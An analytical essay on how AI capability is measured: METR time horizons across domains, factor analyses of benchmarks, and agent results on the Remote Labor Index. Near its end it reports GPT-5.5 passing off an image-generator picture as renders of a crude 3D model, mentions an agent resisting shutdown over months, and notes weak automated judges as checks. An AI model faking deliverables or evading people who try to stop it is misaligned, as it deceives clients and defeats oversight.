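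METR adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and on some benchmarks it counted a task as longer if people often failed it. On OSWorld, where people succeeded 72% of the time, a two-minute task counts as 2/0.72, or about 2.8 minutes. That is the expected total time if one person after another tries the task until somebody succeeds.

| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
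|---|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a screen | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | separate method | about 20 months |

The human times behind these figures are rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 MATH questions, and he based the LiveCodeBench times on how long similar problems had taken him while he prepared for job interviews. If his times were wrong by a factor of two, the horizons would be too, but that wouldn't explain a 40- to 100-fold gap.

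METR counted an hour of self-driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. The data came from a website that combines surveys with tracking apps, and Tesla owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow growth may reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving technology in general.

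### Tasks that get longer without getting harder

Some benchmarks gave no usable horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its score would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR didn't treat this as a horizon of 17 hours, because video length is a poor indicator of how hard a question is.

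A video's length isn't the time a person needs to answer a question about it, because a person can skip to the relevant part. METR also suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps than questions about short ones, because either may depend on a few moments. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between length and success, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions whose authors had marked the footage needed for the answer. Each doubling of that footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, but the true effect could have been zero.

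The prices of the freelance software jobs in SWE-Lancer gave no usable horizon either, because they don't predict whether a model succeeds. In such cases, METR advises reporting a plain percentage or the share of the money that the model earns.

Even the time people actually take on a task can stop predicting how well models do on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, weaker models did worse on questions that took experts longer, but the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, difficulty rose with length much faster than in METR's suite. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's long problems are also harder in other ways.

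A time horizon makes most sense when longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong. Reading a dial or following a line takes few steps, so a model that can't do either task isn't failing because of its length.

### A shared rate without a shared level

METR's results suggest that time horizons double at roughly the same rate in software, maths, science questions and screen work, but not that a model has the same horizon in each.

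A horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, the weaker domain would be about 27 months behind, close to METR's estimate of two years for screen work. If both horizons keep doubling at that rate, the lag and the ratio stay the same. The ratio changes if the rates differ. In 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold while Tesla's doubles, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold.

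Even a horizon 100 times shorter in the weaker domain doesn't explain the most striking failures on short tasks. If a model's software horizon is 27 hours, its horizon in the weaker domain would be about 16 minutes. At a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts that the model fails 8% of one-minute tasks. It would fail half of them only if its horizon were one minute, 1,620 times shorter than its software horizon.

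Some gaps have been nearly that large. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2% on BabyVision, the children's picture puzzles, which took children at most two and a quarter minutes each on average. METR's shortcut turns that score into a horizon of 17 seconds, about 1,000 times shorter than the same model's 4 hours 50 minutes on software. The 17 seconds shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody has shown that BabyVision questions get harder for models as they take people longer. But the gap does show how far a model's level can differ between domains.

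### Did the weak domains catch up?

METR couldn't say in 2025 whether weak domains would catch up or stagnate, because almost all of its evidence on them came from screen work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey from November, still gives the 2025 ratio of 40 to 100. Newer scores allow a rough update. The table applies METR's shortcut and assumes that every task in a test took the same time. For the OSWorld tests, that time is the median, adjusted for human failures in the first version. For BabyVision, it is the children's upper limit.

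| Test | Model | Human time used | Score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Best reported result, May 2025 | 2.8 minutes | 38.1% | 1.6 minutes |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 minutes | 83.5% | 18 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6 hours | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 hours | 44.3% | 74 minutes |
| BabyVision | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.25 minutes | 49.7% | 2.2 minutes |
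| BabyVision | Claude Fable 5, with Python | 2.25 minutes | 90.5% | 30 minutes |

The first row fits METR's estimate. The best software horizon in spring 2025 was o3's 110 minutes, about 70 times longer than 1.6 minutes.

The two results for Claude Opus 4.8 also agree closely, although the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* take people about 48 times as long as those in the first version. This is some evidence that human time works as a measure within screen work, with a slope similar to the one for software. But the agreement is partly luck. About 10% of the original OSWorld tasks have serious errors, and if those tasks were all impossible, the model's horizon on the first version would be 53 minutes instead of 18.

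AI agents seem to have caught up somewhat on screen work compared with software work. The longest public software horizon, 27 hours, is about 22 times Claude Opus 5's 74 minutes on screen work, or about 42 times if the model's lower leaderboard score of 31.4% is correct. Claude Opus 5 was already available in July, and newer models may have narrowed the gap further, but their developers have published only average scores that include credit for partly finished tasks.

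Models caught up faster on picture puzzles. The implied horizon on BabyVision rose about 14-fold in six months, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would give roughly a threefold rise. Some of that gain came from Python, which only the later model could use. Models also caught up on the ARC-AGI-3 games, although those scores can't be converted into horizons.

These are only the weak domains with recent scores. METR's figure for self-driving, for example, ends in 2025. The domains with recent scores may not be typical, as METR warned that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in domains that are about to improve.

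Progress hasn't been uniform within programming either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, including METR's horizons and an index of maths tests. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the speed-up.

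### Why scores that rise together look like one ability

Similar growth in many domains could mean that one ability is behind all of them, or that developers are working on many separate abilities at once. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart using factor analysis and principal component analysis, two related methods for finding a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in a table of scores.

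However, scores can rise together even if the abilities are unrelated. Suppose developers improve models at following lines and at proving theorems through separate work. In three successive years, the average model scores 20%, 50% and 80% on tests of each skill. Within each year, individual models' scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model that is above that year's average at one skill is no more likely to be above average at the other.

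Within a single year, the models' two scores are uncorrelated. Across all three years, the yearly rise contributes a variance of 600 to each test and individual differences contribute 100, so the correlation is 600/700, or 0.86. When two tests have correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance. That is 93% across the three years and 50%, the lowest possible value, within one year. An analyst who pooled the years would find one dominant ability, even though there were two.

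Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed this effect from real scores. Across 19 models and five tests of knowledge, maths, science and code, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he subtracted each test's trend over time, the share fell to 77%. Five unrelated tests would give about 20%, so the trend over time can't explain all of the correlation. Models that do well for their release date on one test tend to do well on the others.

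Krakauer also found smaller groupings beneath the general component. Competition maths was grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. He calls the results provisional because the analysis covers so few models.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger set of 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks from July 2026. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, although the size of the drop is very uncertain. In a smaller set of 58 models, also adjusting for the computing power used in training didn't lower the share further.

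Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For the four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models. Three factors explained 81%, but this small advantage disappeared with a different kind of prediction method. A single number evidently describes most of the differences between models on these tests, but probably not all.

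### Abilities the tests leave out

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a similar point about earlier studies, one of which found three factors and another only one. It argues that this kind of analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

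These analyses largely leave out the abilities behind many failures on short tasks. Krakauer's five tests contain only text. Zhu set aside MMMU-Pro, the one benchmark with pictures, because too few models had scores on it. Adding jigsaws wouldn't produce a factor while every model scored close to zero, because there would be no differences between models to explain.

The analyses also leave out people. If ability were a single scale, whoever did better on one test would do better on all of them, apart from chance. Six-year-olds did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on BabyVision questions, but few of them could do software work that takes a professional five hours. A single scale therefore can't describe both the children and the model, however strongly the models' scores correlate with one another.

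Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including screen work, video and physical prediction. The first component accounted for only about half of the variance. A second component was of borderline significance, and models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5.

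OSWorld and VPCT, which tests whether a model can predict where a ball will land, are on opposite sides of this second component. People do both quickly and early models did both badly, but a model that was good at one wasn't necessarily good at the other. Short tasks that people find easy therefore don't all measure a single ability either.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves every result. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers work on all of them because their customers want them. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced maths.

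Later results fit that reading but don't settle it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the maths deficit may be shrinking, with the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within one point of their general scores. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each earned about 49% of the credit overall. On tasks that need visual precision, GPT-5.5 earned 51% and Claude 44%, so two models with the same average can be useful for different work.

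### Abilities without minutes

The strongest evidence that METR's tasks measure a single ability comes from Fithian's October 2026 study. In its main model, each AI has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. A further step normally converts the AI's ability into a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing.

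Fithian also plotted the abilities without this conversion, after shifting and stretching their scale to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost exact, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. The study's own corrected horizons matched METR's less closely.

The abilities aren't completely independent of human time, because the model uses human time to help estimate each task's difficulty. But the result suggests that METR's horizons mostly measure how well an AI does on the whole suite, expressed in minutes. This makes the errors in human times that Witkin criticised matter less, since they could change the number of minutes and the doubling time while leaving the order of the AIs, and the relative distances between them, much the same.

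The result is not evidence about jigsaws or clocks, because all 228 tasks come from METR's suite. Fithian also lists five conditions for a valid horizon but assumes the three that are in dispute outside software: that the tasks represent the work in question, that one ability and one difficulty are enough to describe the results, and that human time means the same thing across tasks.

Fithian suggests that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty in robotics. The same could be true of other short tasks. For a moving pop-up, the button's speed could predict an agent's failures better than the second or two a person needs to click it. For a jigsaw, the number of pieces might be a better predictor, although more pieces also take people longer.

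### Does difficulty have a unit?

Adam Scholl rejects the idea of a common unit. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), he points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, yet it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring enormous numbers and persuading a hostile leader to end a war are hard in different ways, and Scholl doubts that their difficulty can be compared in hours.

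He also proposes testing measures of agency on humans, the only capable agents we know well. A good measure should help describe how humans differ, but he can't see what it would mean for Isaac Newton to have had a long time horizon. He argues that even within software, making a web page and inventing a new kind of neural network need very different skills.

Some replies under his post dispute the comparison with people. One commenter notes that working memory limits much of human thought, whereas an AI with a far larger memory would have other limits. A measure could therefore suit AIs and not people. Scholl accepts that the two may differ but says nobody yet knows how. Another commenter objects that digging a canal takes a long time only because it is repetitive. METR's definition of a task already excludes much repetitive work.

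Others defend the horizon as an observed regularity that needs no theory. They compare it to scaling laws, the finding that models' prediction errors fall steadily as developers use more data and computing power. Scholl replies that more evidence supports scaling laws, but he accepts that a measure can predict well without being coherent. A co-author of METR's paper objected that Scholl had understated the paper's checks on whether the trend holds elsewhere. Scholl corrected part of his description but still considered the checks narrow for a measure used to forecast transformative AI.

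The nine-benchmark comparison is only a partial answer to him, because it supports the claim that horizons grow similarly in several domains, but not that they are similar in length. One commenter drew much the same conclusion, becoming slightly more confident that horizons double within months in many domains and slightly less confident that a horizon measured in one domain carries over to another.

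Another reply is to use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, instead of hours. Each attempt at a puzzle would count as a game between the solver and the puzzle, and the results would give both a rating. Fithian later did something close to this with METR's data, and the ratings were almost the same as the horizons. So on one suite of software tasks, Scholl's objection makes little difference to how the AIs rank or to the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

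Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that ratings don't supply a true unit either. If a student's chance of beating a rival on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the student's rating has risen by two equal steps, but their mathematical ability hasn't risen by two equal amounts. Hours are easier to interpret than ratings, provided an hour of human work means much the same from one task to the next. That is a reasonable approximation for most software tasks, but a minute spent following a tangled line may have only its length in common with a minute spent finding a bug.

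## Do failures at short tasks stop agents from doing long work?

A long job consists of many short steps. If an agent always fails at a step the job needs, it can't finish the job, however good it is at everything else. Trying again doesn't help, though it might after an occasional slip. This bottleneck argument would make failures on short tasks matter far beyond puzzles.

Whether the argument predicts more failures on longer jobs depends on where the impossible steps occur. If they are scattered at random, a longer job is more likely to contain one. But they may instead belong to particular kinds of job, in which case length should make little difference. An architect's client, for example, may need a 3D model whether the project takes five hours or 50.

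### Why people still write their own emails

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an Epoch AI essay, Ho (2025) asked why AI had not automated ten-minute tasks when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. For example, people were still writing emails, though most take less than an hour. Ho gave three reasons, and only the first was about weak abilities.

Horizons depend on the domain. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that computers of the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days if measured on chess, though nobody would have expected them to handle an inbox. The estimate relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time.

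The second reason is reliability. Ho assumes that raising the odds of success a hundredfold requires tasks about a hundred times shorter, so a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate becomes less than a minute at 99%. By the same rule, a 27-hour horizon becomes about 16 minutes, which is long enough for most emails. Better models have therefore weakened this reason, if their lapse rate is very low.

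The third reason is missing context. One of Ho's examples is an email about a possible job. An AI could write a fluent reply, but it doesn't know whether he wants the job or when he is free to talk. He could easily give it his calendar, but giving it everything he has said in conversation would mean recording those conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

Failing for lack of context doesn't show that an agent lacks ability, because a skilled stranger couldn't answer the email either. Researchers can separate the two by giving agents only work that a stranger could do from the files provided. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Remote Labor Index* with 240 freelance projects, each with a written brief and all the files needed. Professionals had already completed the projects, in a median time of 11.5 hours.

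### Going round a weak step

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that an agent doesn't have to do each step the way a person would, and can often use code instead of a cursor. One project in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) requires a web page with a map that shades each country by its happiness score. Clicking a country must also highlight it in a second chart. An agent can write a program that reads the spreadsheet, colours the map and links the charts, without pressing a button on a screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a broadly similar data visualization in 2025.

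An agent can also use text instead of an image. Suppose it has to record the pressure on a gauge every hour. If the gauge saves its readings to a file, the agent can copy the number from the file instead of reading the dial. Receiving the state of a physics game as text helped Gemini 3 Pro in the same way.

A person can instead do the step that the agent fails. In another RLI project, a professional took about 30 hours to arrange "Singing in the Rain" from a recording for a given list of instruments. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes transcribing music as still out of reach for agents in July 2026. But a musician could write down the tune and chords and leave the agent to write the instrumental parts. RLI gives no credit for this, because it tests whether agents can do the whole project alone. The instructions in the 2025 study told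 agents not to ask questions.

An agent can't work around a weak ability when that ability is what the client is paying for. The Center for AI Safety's other example of a skill agents lack is playtesting a real-time game. A script could press the keys quickly enough to win, as GPT-5.5's did in OSWorld 2.0, but that wouldn't show whether the game is too fast for a human player. An agent also can't avoid reading a dial if the only record of the reading is a photograph.

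Agents sometimes find a workaround that doesn't accomplish the task. One RLI client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, along with the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and then made an attractive picture with an image generator. The picture didn't show the model, so it was useless as a guide to what the client would be building.

### Why evaluators rejected the work

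In RLI, three evaluators compare an agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the 2025 study, evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time and took 11.4 minutes on average. The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the faults from about 400 evaluations. One piece of work could have several.

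| Fault | Share of agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that changes from one view to the next |

The study describes the errors as often glaring but doesn't count how many rejections came from faults a person would see at once. The table allows a rough estimate. People can usually find a missing part or a corrupt file just by opening the work, and between 36% and 53% of the agents' work must have had at least one of these two faults, depending on how often they occurred together. Some of the faults in the poor-quality work would have been just as obvious.

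Many of these rejections don't show that a short step blocked a long job, because a fault that takes a second to see can take days to fix. For example, noticing that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes is a short task, but making the rest of the video is a long one. The corrupt files are better examples of a short step blocking a long job, since an agent that opened its own work before sending it would have found the problem. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, especially when that means looking, listening or trying something out.

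### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on RLI rose slowly for several months and then quickly.

| Reported | Agent or model | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
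| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The scores up to July are on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. Anthropic lists the rest on its product page for Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November.

Better models account for only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, so their scores probably understated what the models could do. By July, agents had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found the second agent especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models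 tested in July.

Even so, progress has been fast. In a reply to Ho, Thomas Kwa of METR predicted that tests closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates to other tests. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a slope of 0.6, the odds of success on a software task of fixed length would rise about ninefold in 13 months. On RLI, they rose 27-fold, from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10. Much of what kept agents from doing most of this work in 2025 was therefore temporary.

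In the July results, success did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. This counts against the version of the bottleneck argument in which impossible steps are scattered at random, and is consistent with those steps belonging to particular kinds of work. The evidence is thin because even Claude Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, and freelancers reported their own hours. The Center for AI Safety concluded that it could not calculate a time horizon for RLI.

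A comparison with GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, also suggests that the kind of work matters. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while RLI leans heavily towards pictures, video and 3D models. Brand and Burnham report that experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's on 71% of GDPval tasks. The same model scored 2.5% on RLI. RLI projects take people about four times as long, but at a slope of 0.6 the extra length would lower the score only from 71% to about 42%. The kind of work probably explains much of the remaining gap, though differences in software and time limits may explain some of it.

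However, overcoming failures at short tasks hasn't been enough to let agents do long work. In July, Claude Fable 5 nearly matched adults on BabyVision's picture puzzles but failed 84% of RLI projects. One of them was to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. The result looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but up close, the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, a fault that a jeweller would notice but a child wouldn't. We don't know why evaluators rejected 58.7% of Claude Fable 5.2's work, because Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown.

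A perfect score wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers either, because RLI leaves out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents score highly, people will delegate more of the work and spend more time checking it. People would then be doing the steps that agents do badly, as in the musical example.

### Does failing a child's puzzle make an agent safe?

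Some sceptics infer from failures like these that AI is much less capable than its reputation suggests. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* saw the 2.5% result as a reason to doubt claims that AI was about to take over remote work. Understanding AI treated slow progress on images as a possible sign that general intelligence is far away. These conclusions are about jobs and general intelligence. A sceptic who wanted to conclude that the agents can't be dangerous would also have to assume that an agent needs broad competence to do serious harm.

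Anthropic's account of its own models contradicts that assumption. The company warns that people could misuse Claude Fable 5.2's skills in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build bioweapons, so its safeguards block or limit the model's help in these areas. The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, is an even clearer case. It failed more than four in five RLI projects, but Anthropic wrote in its safety report that the model had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any it had released. A version with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 78.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws.

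This shows that a model with uneven abilities can still have dangerous skills, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. In the same report, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions as "low". It raised the rating from "very low" because of incidents during tests of hacking ability.

Attackers can also often choose their target and method, whereas freelancers must deliver what the client asks for. If an agent can't get past a login page with a moving pop-up, it can try a different server through the command line. One success in 20 attempts might be enough for a thief, though it would be a terrible record for a freelancer. An agent's weaknesses offer more protection when the attacker needs one particular target, or when a single clumsy mistake would reveal the attack.

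Cyberattacks, fraud by message and the design of a harmful protein can all be done mainly through text and code. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, which involves handling materials, reading instruments and noticing when something has gone wrong. An agent's poor vision would be little obstacle if a skilled person did the laboratory work, but it could matter a great deal if the person relied on the agent to spot mistakes.

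Agents' weak abilities matter most for harms they would have to cause without human help. An agent controlling robots would have to judge how objects fit and move, and react in time. Weakness at these tasks may not prevent harm for long, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on a simulated robotics test and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. An agent trying to keep running for months while people tried to stop it might never need to interpret an image, but it would need to notice changes and recover from its own mistakes, since uncorrected errors add up over a long run.

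Weak abilities can also cause harm, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to recognise that it was publishing a secret key. A second agent used as a check may not catch such faults. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on RLI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for instance, the judge had to open the 3D model and look at its shape, but it was bad at operating that kind of software too.
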